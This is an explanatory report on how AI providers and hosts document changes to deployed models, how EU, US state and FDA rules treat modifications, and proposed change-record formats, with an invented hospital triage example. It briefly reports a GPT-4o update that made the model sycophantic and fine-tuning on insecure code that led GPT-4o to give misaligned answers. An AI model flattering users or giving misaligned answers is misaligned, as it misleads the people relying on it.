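DeepSeek's changelog lists ten releases behind the alias deepseek-chat in 19 months. DeepSeek published these updates, so they were not silent, but a program that calls deepseek-chat keeps running after each release, and its owner may not notice the change without reading the changelog. DeepSeek also scored zero on all seven of the scorecard's questions about safety evaluations, so even a developer who knew which release was running would have had little to compare it with.

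Anthropic comes closest to a complete chain. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, its model identifiers have had no date but still refer to fixed snapshots, and the company says in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This sensibly avoids understating a danger, but those figures do not describe the model that customers get. Names without dates are also easy to mistake for aliases. Abraham and Bucknall list claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias in one passage, although they also say that Anthropic's names from that generation on are fixed.

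Even if every provider named the snapshot it tested, customers would still have to trust that they were using that snapshot. The provider supplies the model name in each reply, and no provider offers a public way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers in use match those in the evaluation.

### Hosts that publish more

Abraham and Bucknall asked four further questions about seven companies that host models. Fireworks scored two out of four and the other six scored three, but hosts with the same score can have very different practices.

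Replicate identifies each version of a deployed model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. For example, a hospital that tested a model there in March and recorded its hash could request the same version in June, because the hash cannot be reassigned to a different version. Groq also scored three, although it automatically redirects requests for some older Llama names to newer models.

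Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator who has recorded the hash can later verify that the model is bit-for-bit identical. This is slightly too strong, because customers still have to trust that Replicate is running the version it names. But the hash makes accidental substitution much less likely, and an inspector with access to the servers could check the running version against it.

Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts that publishes the numerical precision of the models it serves. It runs gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same weights at a precision it does not disclose. Precision takes up one column in a table, so the other hosts could presumably publish it too.

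Two services with the same model name may behave differently for reasons that a customer cannot see unless the provider publishes them. For example, Microsoft's Azure puts a content filter in front of OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own developer interface does not have that filter. An application that moves from OpenAI's interface to Azure may start to refuse requests it used to answer.

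Hosts also retire the same model at different times. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own interface on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service planned to keep it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired one of its Command R models in September 2025, and Bedrock's retirement date for that model was eleven months later. The gap can confuse customers, but it can also help a tester who did not collect a large enough baseline in time. The tester can keep querying the old model at the host that still offers it, after checking that the two services gave similar answers while both were running.

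A host's score does not reliably indicate how often it changes its models. Fireworks had the lowest score and the highest rate of suspected changes in the 2025 monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues. But Azure had the third-highest rate and scored as well as any other host.

### What OpenAI's release notes contain

OpenAI got the most points, so its release notes should be among the better examples of current practice. Some entries are specific enough to test. On 16 March 2026, for example, OpenAI wrote that it had updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…". Anyone with saved answers from before and after that date could compare how often such phrases appear.

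Other entries contain almost no detail. The whole entry for GPT-4o mini on 5 November 2024 is one sentence giving the date of the update and the groups of users affected. In August 2024, OpenAI said that it had updated GPT-4o because users tended to prefer the new version, but that it could not say exactly how the answers differed. It called measuring and communicating such changes "an ongoing area of research in itself".

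Release notes also tend to describe what a company hoped an update would do. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had become more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. The update made the model sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it a few days later. The entry gave the correct date and model, but it would have misled readers about the update's effect.

Some changes have no entry of their own. In early June 2025 OpenAI replaced the o4-mini snapshot in use with one meant to improve the length of answers. Less than a week later it went back to the previous snapshot, because its monitoring software had detected more answers flagged for their content. The release notes have an entry for the reversal but none for the original change, so customers who relied on them learned of the update only when it ended. (This is also a rare public example of a fault that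 a provider's own monitoring caught after release.)

A year later, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to make its conversation livelier and improve how it handles requests with several requirements (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*). The company announced this on X and in its ChatGPT release notes. Its separate model release notes have an entry for the previous update to GPT-5.5 Instant, on 28 May, but none for this one. OpenAI also has a changelog for developers and a status page for faults. A customer would have to combine several of these sources to reconstruct one model's history.

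Even incomplete release notes can help outsiders interpret test results. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5's behaviour with troubled users improved between August and October 2025. On 3 October, OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise and respond better to signs of distress. It also changed ChatGPT's routing so that GPT-5 Instant would handle some sensitive conversations that had previously gone to reasoning models. The new training probably explains at least part of the improvement, which would mean that the weights had changed. However, OpenAI did not name the new snapshot or mention the alias that the researchers had tested.

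OpenAI can be exact about other kinds of change. In July 2026, *Белешке о издању*, the Serbian edition of its product release notes, gave 31 August as the date when GPT-5.4 would stop being available in Codex to people signed in through ChatGPT. It named the replacement and listed the saved settings that customers should update first. An entry from the day before reported price cuts of 80% and 20%. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI doubled the Codex allowance on two subscription plans on 29 October. Customers would soon notice a mistake in a price or an allowance because they can see these for themselves, but they are less able to check a vague description of a model's tone.

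### An outage and a mistaken setting

Companies also explain outages much more fully than changes in behaviour. On 25 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT, Codex and the developer interface got errors for about 51 minutes and, after a recovery, for another 34. OpenAI's incident report (2026) gives the times to the minute and traces the cause to a configuration update that changed the routing in a way an internal service could not handle. Engineers reversed the update and tried to block it, but a bug in the deployment software stopped the block from working, and an automated process reinstalled the faulty configuration. OpenAI fixed the bug and described four kinds of further precaution, including longer monitoring before a change reaches everyone.

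On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on questions at the Standard and Light settings, because users preferred faster answers. It also accidentally shortened the time at the Extended setting, which people choose when they want a more thorough answer. OpenAI restored Extended 25 days later, on 4 February, and described both changes in an entry of that date. It did not publish the old or new thinking times, how the mistake happened, how it was discovered, or what would prevent another.

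An outage is easier to describe than a change in behaviour, because a request visibly succeeds or fails. This may explain why OpenAI struggles to describe a change in tone, but not the entry about thinking time, which depends on a setting that somebody had changed and could have reported. Anthropic's reports on Claude in 2025 and 2026 also show that a company can give a full account of a behavioural fault. A more likely reason that outages are reported more fully is that they force a company to respond at once, while few customers can prove that a model has been thinking for less time than it should.

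In the July outage, OpenAI's deployment software installed a configuration that engineers knew was faulty and had marked as blocked. An as-maintained record can list approved and rejected configurations, but the list protects customers only if the deployment software enforces it.

### Published prompts and reused safety documents

System prompts are the easiest component to publish in full because they are ordinary text. xAI put Grok's prompts on GitHub after the unauthorised edit of May 2025. GitHub keeps earlier versions of a file, so readers can see which words changed and when xAI posted the change. Anthropic discloses the default system prompt for at least one of its products, judging by Wan and colleagues, who gave it full marks on a group of questions that covers such disclosure. When a provider publishes the wording from before and after an edit, outsiders can measure the edit's effect,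 just as Anthropic's engineers in 2026 measured the effect of a line in Claude Code's prompt that instructed it to be brief.

A published prompt covers only its own product, so a user could not have found that instruction in the prompt for a different Anthropic product. The published text is also the approved version, which may differ from the one in use. If an employee secretly edited the working copy of Grok's prompt again, the copy on GitHub might well stay the same.

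Providers update their safety documents mainly when they release a new model. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine publish safety comparisons between versions. Google, for example, reports in its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro how refusal rates have changed since Gemini 3 Pro. xAI used the card for Grok 4.1 to correct an error in an earlier report. These documents are the closest thing to a maintained safety record, but they usually compare one release with the next and leave out the smaller changes in between.

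A company may also apply an existing system card to a new configuration. When OpenAI launched o3-pro in June 2025, it described the model as a version of o3 that thinks for longer, and referred readers to o3's system card for safety details instead of publishing an addendum with new results. The old results may well have been a good guide, but a model that gets better at difficult science questions by thinking for longer could also get better at dangerous ones, and only a new test would show by how much. UN Regulation No. 156 requires a carmaker to explain in writing why the old tests still cover the vehicle. The only reason OpenAI gives in its release notes is that o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3.

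### Contract limits on outside testing

Outsiders could fill some of these gaps with their own tests, but many contracts discourage it. Of the six providers that Abraham and Bucknall counted as restricting benchmarking, only Cohere does so explicitly, forbidding use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing products, which the companies could try to apply to benchmarking.

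Counting both kinds of clause as a restriction is a strict reading, because a ban on competing products does not obviously apply to a university researcher who sends a model 500 questions and publishes the scores. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a clause, and that benchmarking was reportedly among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic. Chauvin and colleagues monitored OpenAI's and xAI's models for months and published their findings.

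The clauses are more likely to deter a company whose own product depends on the model. Such a company has the best reason to test every update and probably the best data for doing so, but it risks losing access to the model if it publishes an unwelcome result. It may therefore keep its results private, and the provider's other customers will have to discover the same change themselves.

Providers that disclose more do not always allow benchmarking. Cohere earned 62.9% of the scorecard points available to it, compared with 62.2% for OpenAI, although two of the questions do not apply to Cohere because it has no chatbot. Yet Cohere has the most explicit ban on benchmarking. Together AI publishes the precision of its models but also forbids "competitive analysis or benchmarking". Only DeepSeek, AI21 and Meta have terms that allow benchmarking, and none of them scored above the average for disclosure.

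## What the law requires to be recorded when a system changes

Providers publish most information about changes voluntarily, but laws in the European Union and the United States now require some of it. The laws differ in which products they cover, when the record must be updated and who receives it. To compare them, suppose a company rewrites an AI product's system prompt without changing the weights, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it removed the brevity instruction from Claude Code.

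### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for credit. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the documentation must identify the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, and describe the relevant changes the provider makes during the system's life. This documentation is close to an as-maintained specification, although the Act doesn't define "relevant". The provider must keep it for ten years and show it to the authorities on request, but customers have no general right to see it.

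The Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, partly to help people identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An investigator needs to match the log of what the system did on a given day with the technical documentation that describes the system as it was then. However, the Act does not explicitly require log entries to include the software version. It lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, and the version isn't among them.

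The rules on post-market monitoring require the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still complies. This could detect unintended drift, such as a gradual change in the people who apply for a job.

A bigger change can require a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The provider often carries this out itself. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that meets two conditions:

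1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the original conformity assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

If a customer or another company makes such a change and the system remains high-risk, that company takes on the provider's duties.

The first condition exempts changes planned in advance, and Article 43(4) sets out the exemption for systems that continue to learn after sale. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool plans to retrain it every three months on new applications. If the maker described the retraining and its expected effects in the original documentation and assessed them then, retraining within that description is not a substantial modification, but retraining that goes beyond it could be.

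The second condition depends largely on the provider's judgement, but an inspector can check that judgement against the accuracy figure that the Act requires in the system's instructions for use. If the declared figure is 92% and an update lowers the system's accuracy to 85%, the provider would find it hard to argue that compliance was unaffected. The declared figure works like a baseline, but only for the qualities that the provider chose to measure.

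None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's Council, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Some other parts of the Act began to apply on 2 December 2026, but they don't require a record of changes. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists them as new prohibitions and a duty on the providers of older systems to comply with the transparency rules for synthetic media and text.

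Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Under Recital 177 of the Act, a significant design change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A provider that wants to rely on the exemption in 2029 may have to show that its system is still essentially the one it was selling in 2027, which will be difficult without a dated record of the earlier system.

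### General-purpose models and the one-third rule

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking them since August 2026. Article 53 requires the provider to document the model, keep the documentation up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Providers must also supply information to companies that build products on the model.

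The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Companies that sign its transparency chapter fill in a standard form, revise it when the information changes, including for new versions of the model, and keep the old editions for ten years after the model's release. The form covers the model's architecture, size, training data and energy use, among other things, but little about routing, filters or prompts.

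The Code has additional provisions for the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The report also describes the versions in use and the model's intended behaviour, and includes the system prompt.

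A provider must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The Code's examples of causes include further training, access to new tools and more computation per answer, so an update may be required even if the weights haven't changed. If the provider causes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change. Each update includes a changelog with a version number, a date and the reasons for the revision. This changelog is the closest thing to a maintenance log in EU law on general-purpose models, but it records revisions to the report, so a change that doesn't materially undermine the case for accepting the risks may never appear in it.

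The Code also requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with three exceptions. The first applies if the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (such as its tools and permissions) have not changed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets these rules, says instead that OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's "capabilities have not materially changed". The April 2025 change to GPT-4o altered what the model tended to do much more than what it could do. Under OpenAI's wording, a similar change might not require an update at the six-monthly check, although the company also promises one whenever something materially undermines the case for accepting the risks.

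The other two exceptions apply if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. Developers release new models so often that a model could be superseded before its first six-monthly update is due.

A company that modifies another company's model may become the provider of the modified model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold for this, which is met when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification.

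Few companies are likely to cross the threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens. The computing power used to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a company would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. A set of 6,000 examples with 500 tokens each contains 3 million tokens, and the threshold is about 1.7 million times larger. Yet training on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Abraham and Bucknall add that the threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and does not address many changes to the software around a model.

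### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws cover "frontier models", whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and focus on catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons.

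The three texts have almost the same trigger for a transparency report. A developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian text, requires the report to give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and the developer's website and a way to contact it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the part outside evaluators played. A developer can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

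The list does not include a version identifier or a description of the modification. A developer could therefore publish a complete and lawful report on a modified model without saying what it had changed.

None of the three laws defines "substantially modified", as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes for Illinois. Each requires large developers to explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires this explanation "in detail", while the California and Illinois laws require a description of how the developer "approaches" the question. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but they don't have to write down a test for when one is due.

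This approach lets developers adapt the test to their own products, but it gives them little reason to be precise. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a company promises a new report whenever refusals of dangerous requests fall by two percentage points, a regulator can check whether it kept the promise, so the company is much safer promising only to use careful judgement.

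OpenAI's framework, which is also its official framework under SB 53, contains no explicit test for substantial modification. The closest passage is about Model Reports, but its promise of updates covers only models subject to the EU's Act. OpenAI also says that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. These passages don't let a reader determine whether a particular update requires a report, though OpenAI could argue that together they describe how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

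Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework for the same purpose. When it announced the framework, the company called for a federal law that would require developers to update their system cards when they substantially modify a model. Such a law would have the same gap unless Congress defined substantial modification.

Illinois goes further than the other states in two ways. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can check claims about a model more easily. From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and assesses the company's internal controls. If the company has kept a list of the year's changes, which the Act does not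 expressly require, the auditor could ask for it and check whether the company applied its own test to each change. This would resemble the review of an aircraft's records.

Illinois does not require frameworks until 2028 either, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, but the law's section on transparency reports has no such delay. So throughout 2027, Illinois will apparently require reports on substantially modified models without requiring developers to explain which modifications they count as substantial. This gap will have little effect on companies that already publish a framework in California.

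The states have stricter rules for changes to a developer's paperwork than for changes to a model's behaviour. A large developer that materially modifies its safety framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. In New York, it must also file a statement that lists its owners and its offices in the state, and renew it whenever that information changes materially, which could include opening a new office. A change that made the model refuse fewer requests might not require a new filing.

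An older Californian law, AB 2013, defines a substantial modification as any update that materially changes the functionality or performance of a generative AI system or service, including the results of retraining or fine-tuning. As CalMatters summarises the law, developers must post documentation about their training data before they release a generative AI system or a substantial modification of one. The definition depends on the effect of a change and applies to the whole service, so it could cover changes to prompts and filters as well as weights, but developers only have to document the training data.

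### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the nearest legal counterpart to an as-maintained record for AI. The maker of a cleared medical device normally needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrains its software every few months could spend much of its time waiting for clearance. In December 2022 Congress confirmed that the FDA may approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without another application.

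An early example is Caption Guidance, software that analyses ultrasound images of the heart as they form and shows nurses and other staff without specialist training how to move the probe. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and highlighted the maker's use of a predetermined change control plan in its 2021 action plan for AI medical software. The FDA's rules for this type of device require a protocol for future changes, which must state how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and how the maker will test smaller changes.

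The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts. The ultrasound examples below are hypothetical.

**The description of modifications** lists the specific changes the maker intends to make, such as retraining the software to work with another company's probe. It also says whether the maker will install each update automatically or by hand, and whether every device will get the same update or some will adapt to their own hospital. If devices adapt locally, each one needs its own record, as each aircraft does.

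**The modification protocol** describes how the maker will carry out and test each change, including the data, retraining, performance tests and release procedure. The maker sets the pass mark in advance. For the new probe, the pass mark might be that users get pictures good enough for a diagnosis in at least 90% of patients. If the retrained software reaches only 87%, the maker can't release it under the plan.

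**The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. Under the guidance, the maker should compare each modified version of the device with the unmodified version, and consider how the modifications affect one another and what their combined effect is. These steps should reveal a series of small declines that each look acceptable on their own.

Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker documents each change in its own quality system, where inspectors can read it. The guidance also recommends telling users that the device has such a plan and updating its labelling as changes take effect. For a change outside the plan, the maker must decide whether it needs a new clearance. If it decides it doesn't, it should keep a written record of its reasons, under FDA guidance. In either case, the record should include a dated entry for the change and an explanation.

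This system works partly because each device has a narrow use. The makers of an ultrasound guide can list most of the changes they will want and test each one against a single clear standard. The provider of a general chatbot would have trouble doing either. A plan also covers only intended changes, so it would not have included the misrouted requests and compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025. However, a maker that followed the plan's protocol would have had test results from before the faults to compare with new ones.

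### A new system prompt with the same weights

For a high-risk system in the EU, a change to the prompt would probably have to be recorded in the technical documentation. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool adds a line telling the model to favour recent experience. The Act regulates the whole system, so the documentation covers the prompt, and a new ranking rule is very likely a relevant change. It may also be a substantial modification, depending on its effects. The line could lower the ranking of parents who took a career break, and if the maker had not planned for this, the system might need a new conformity assessment. A line that only shortened the tool's explanations would probably not require one.

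A prompt can also bring a system under these rules. An employer that instructs a general chatbot to rank applicants has changed the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one. Under Article 25, the employer can then become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The one-third rule would not apply to the employer, because writing a prompt uses no training computation.

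A new system prompt would probably not change the standard documentation form for a general-purpose model. The Model Report contains the system prompt, but a new prompt requires an immediate update only if it materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks. Removing an instruction to refuse questions about nerve agents might do so. Otherwise the AI Office would see the new wording in the next report, perhaps six months later, and might not learn of any versions in between.

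Under the three state laws, whether a developer must record a prompt change depends on the developer's own test, but the texts suggest that it need not. The laws cover models rather than products, and their rules for counting training computation mention "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", which suggests that the legislators had changes to the weights in mind. The laws' purpose could support the opposite reading, since a prompt that removes a safeguard can increase the danger as much as retraining can. A developer that took this view could include prompts in its framework and would then have to comply with it.

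The states' incident-reporting rules would not fill the gap, because they cover unauthorised modification of a model's weights that causes death or injury. The employee who secretly edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 did not change the weights, and nobody was reported hurt, so that clause would not require an identical edit to be reported today.

The maker of a medical device would have to record a prompt change in its files whether or not the device's change control plan mentioned prompts. If the plan covered rewording and set fixed cases that the new version must pass, the maker could release the new prompt as soon as it passed them.

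| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Entry for a new prompt? | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably | Authorities, on request |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | In force | Probably not | AI Office, on request |
| Code of Practice: Model Report | In force for companies that signed | At the next update; at once if the safety case is undermined | AI Office |
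| EU one-third rule | In force | No | None |
| SB 53 | In force | Only if the developer's own test includes prompts | Public |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Take effect on 1 January 2027 | The same | Public |
| AB 2013 | In force | Possibly, but about training data only | Public |
| FDA rules for devices | In force | Yes | Maker and FDA inspectors |

Under the rules most likely to require a record of a prompt change, that record mostly goes to officials, and the rules that require publication mostly don't cover prompts. A customer whose chatbot starts giving worse answers after a prompt change is therefore unlikely to find the cause in any document that these laws require a company to publish.

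## Designs for an as-maintained record, and the objections to them

The law leaves companies largely free to decide what a record of changes looks like. Researchers and standards groups have proposed several formats, which differ in what they contain and what triggers an update.

### Reports and lists of parts

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document, the Reward Report, for systems that keep changing after release because their makers retrain them or use feedback from users. The first five of its six sections cover who runs the system, what it is meant to achieve, whom it affects, how it works and how its designers tested it. The sixth, on maintenance, states how often the designers will revisit the report and which events should prompt an earlier review, such as a safety measure crossing a set limit. It also contains a changelog,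 with the date of each update, the reason for it and what the designers have learned since. Gilbert and colleagues regard the changelog as the main difference between their format and earlier ones.

The paper includes example reports for four systems. One was BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve using feedback from users. The researchers worked with Meta's designers and raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model and which outputs would make the company take it offline. The examples show that the format suits real systems, but not whether anyone will keep the reports up to date, because each is a first edition.

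Gilbert later co-wrote a criticism of the format, *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023), which points out that Reward Reports don't track a system's performance on key measures over time. It suggests sorting users' comments by the seven measures in HELM, a standard set of tests for language models, and adding the results to each new edition. Without measurements, a changelog has the same weakness as OpenAI's release notes, which often describe an update's purpose but not its effects.

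An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of an AI system's parts. It grew out of the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that users can check whether they have one with a newly discovered flaw. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 90 people extended SPDX to cover AI. They considered 103 possible fields and kept 36, on matters such as a model's version, training data, licence and known limitations. They made only a few fields compulsory because they thought people would ignore a complete list. The extension came out in April 2024 as part of SPDX 3.0.

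Companies have tried these lists on real products. Rajbahadur and colleagues, for example, report a case study at a multinational firm. But *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes adoption as limited, partly because the lists take manual work to maintain and partly because the competing standards confuse developers.

A bill of materials is usually closer to an as-built description than an as-maintained one. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 with the evidence a security reviewer would want, and finds that neither has an explicit place for the results of tests on the running system. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes a shift in the standards towards including settings and the environment in which a model runs. For now, a developer who produces a new bill of materials with each release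 may leave out a routing change made between releases.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a log that ties each deployment's approved configuration to a time and place. The log includes the prompts, output settings, tools and filters, and lists the people who can change the system or roll it back. It leaves out low-level settings unless they help explain the system's behaviour.

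### Safety cases, gates and triggers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers write them for systems such as railways and nuclear plants. In a dynamic safety case, engineers tie the argument to measurements from the system in use and revise it when the measurements change. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives the example of a self-taxiing aircraft, using safety measurements to update the estimate of risk.

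Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a template for systems that keep changing. Its main claim is that "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U." The company supports the claim with evidence that

- it followed its procedure for changes;
- the new version did not score significantly worse than the previous one, or than another system chosen for comparison;
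- measurements from live use are within limits set in advance;
- somebody checked and approved the revised safety case.

Practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce", according to Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper on robots that work alongside people. Lee and colleagues tried their approach on a government system in which GPT-4o replaces one of two people who score bids for contracts, but they used a different template, which compares the new process with the old human one. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published work, describes an existing example of the kind of monitoring that a dynamic safety case needs. This is ACR Assess-AI, which tracks medical-imaging AI at several healthcare facilities after installation.

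Chishti and colleagues start from the needs of one product. Its deployer writes a "production contract" that lists the behaviours the product depends on and sets a pass mark for each. The deployer groups its tests by type of risk, and a "compatibility gate" blocks any new model version that misses a pass mark until somebody reviews it. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, always produce valid structured output and never break a security rule.

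Perfect scores are hard to verify. The trial of this approach used 25 prompts with three to five runs each, so at most 125 runs per model. Even if 125 independent runs contained no violation, the true violation rate could be about 2.4%, since a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing every run (0.976¹²⁵ ≈ 0.05). A gate also works only if the deployer can stay on the old version. When a provider points an alias to a new model, that model is in use before the deployer has tested it, and the deployer can only react, for instance by rewording its prompts or switching to a fallback.

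Abraham and Bucknall concentrate on when a record needs updating. They would replace legal terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each of which starts a different duty:

- **Capability:** if a change moves scores on a set of benchmarks beyond a threshold, clearly alters what the model refuses or gives it a new dangerous ability, the provider repeats the full safety evaluation.
- **Drift:** if answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a threshold, the provider updates its documentation.
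- **Component:** if the provider changes a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing rule, tool, tokenizer or computing budget, it logs and discloses the change within a fixed period.

The triggers are still a proposal, and Abraham and Bucknall give thresholds only as illustrations. The component trigger would be the easiest to apply, because an engineer who edits a prompt knows at once that it has fired, while the other two require a measurement and a chosen threshold. However, the component trigger's list does not include the weights or the precision at which a host stores them, so changes to those would count only if they moved the measurements past a threshold.

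### A triage assistant over one year

Suppose a hospital has an assistant that reads what patients type when they arrive at the emergency department and suggests how urgently each should be seen. A nurse decides. The hospital fine-tuned an open model on its own notes, and a cloud company hosts it. The hospital, the changes and all the numbers below are invented.

The hospital's main test consists of 1,000 written descriptions of urgent cases. Each version of the assistant rates every case five times at a temperature of 0.2, and the hospital uses the most frequent rating. A version's score is the number of cases it rates as urgent. In each test, the hospital runs the new version, the previous version and the original January version on the same server. This matters because Kaplan found that an unmodified model's scores could differ by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances.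 For simplicity, each version in the example gets the same score whenever the hospital reruns it.

| | Baseline | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 January | 9 March | 2 June | 24 August | 16 November |
| Component | Whole system | Precision of weights | System prompt | Reasoning limit | Fine-tuned weights |
| Identifier | Weights a41f (16-bit), prompt 1, limit of 2,000 tokens | Weights 7c09 (8-bit copy of a41f) | Prompt 2 | Limit of 500 tokens | Weights e2d8 (8-bit) |
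| Reason | Launch | Lower hosting costs | Nurses wanted shorter answers | Long waits at busy times | Train on recent notes |
| Proposed by | IT team | Host | Nurses | IT team | IT team |
| Approved by | Clinical safety board | IT manager | Head of nursing | IT manager | Clinical safety board |
| Test rerun | Urgent cases | Urgent cases | Urgent cases | Urgent cases | Urgent cases |
| Reasoning limit in test | 2,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 500 tokens | 500 tokens |
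| Urgent cases recognised | 950 | 942 | 933 | 926 | 918 |
| Points gained or lost since previous version (95% interval) | – | −0.8 (−1.7 to +0.1) | −0.9 (−1.9 to +0.1) | −0.7 (−1.6 to +0.2) | −0.8 (−1.7 to +0.1) |
| Points gained or lost since January (95% interval) | – | −0.8 (−1.7 to +0.1) | −1.7 (−2.9 to −0.5) | −2.4 (−3.8 to −1.0) | −3.2 (−4.7 to −1.7) |
| Known deviations | Misreads babies' ages given in weeks, so nurses rate all babies | As before | Ages fixed by new prompt; sometimes omits its reasons | Also gives no rating for 1 long description in 200 | As for change 3 |
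| Evidence expires | 12 July | 9 September | 2 December | 24 February | 16 May |

The intervals come from the cases whose result flipped. With change 1, the assistant missed 14 cases that it used to recognise and recognised 6 that it used to miss. If b cases are newly missed and c newly recognised out of n, then

fall = (b − c) / n, with a margin of error of about 1.96 × √(b + c) / n.

For change 1, this gives a fall of 8/1,000, or 0.8 points, with a margin of 1.96 × √20 / 1,000, or about 0.9 points. The interval includes zero, so the fall could be due to chance. The same is true of every other change when the hospital compares each version with the one just before it. By Kaplan's standard of 2.8 standard errors, a test of this size would reliably detect only falls of about 1.3 points or more.

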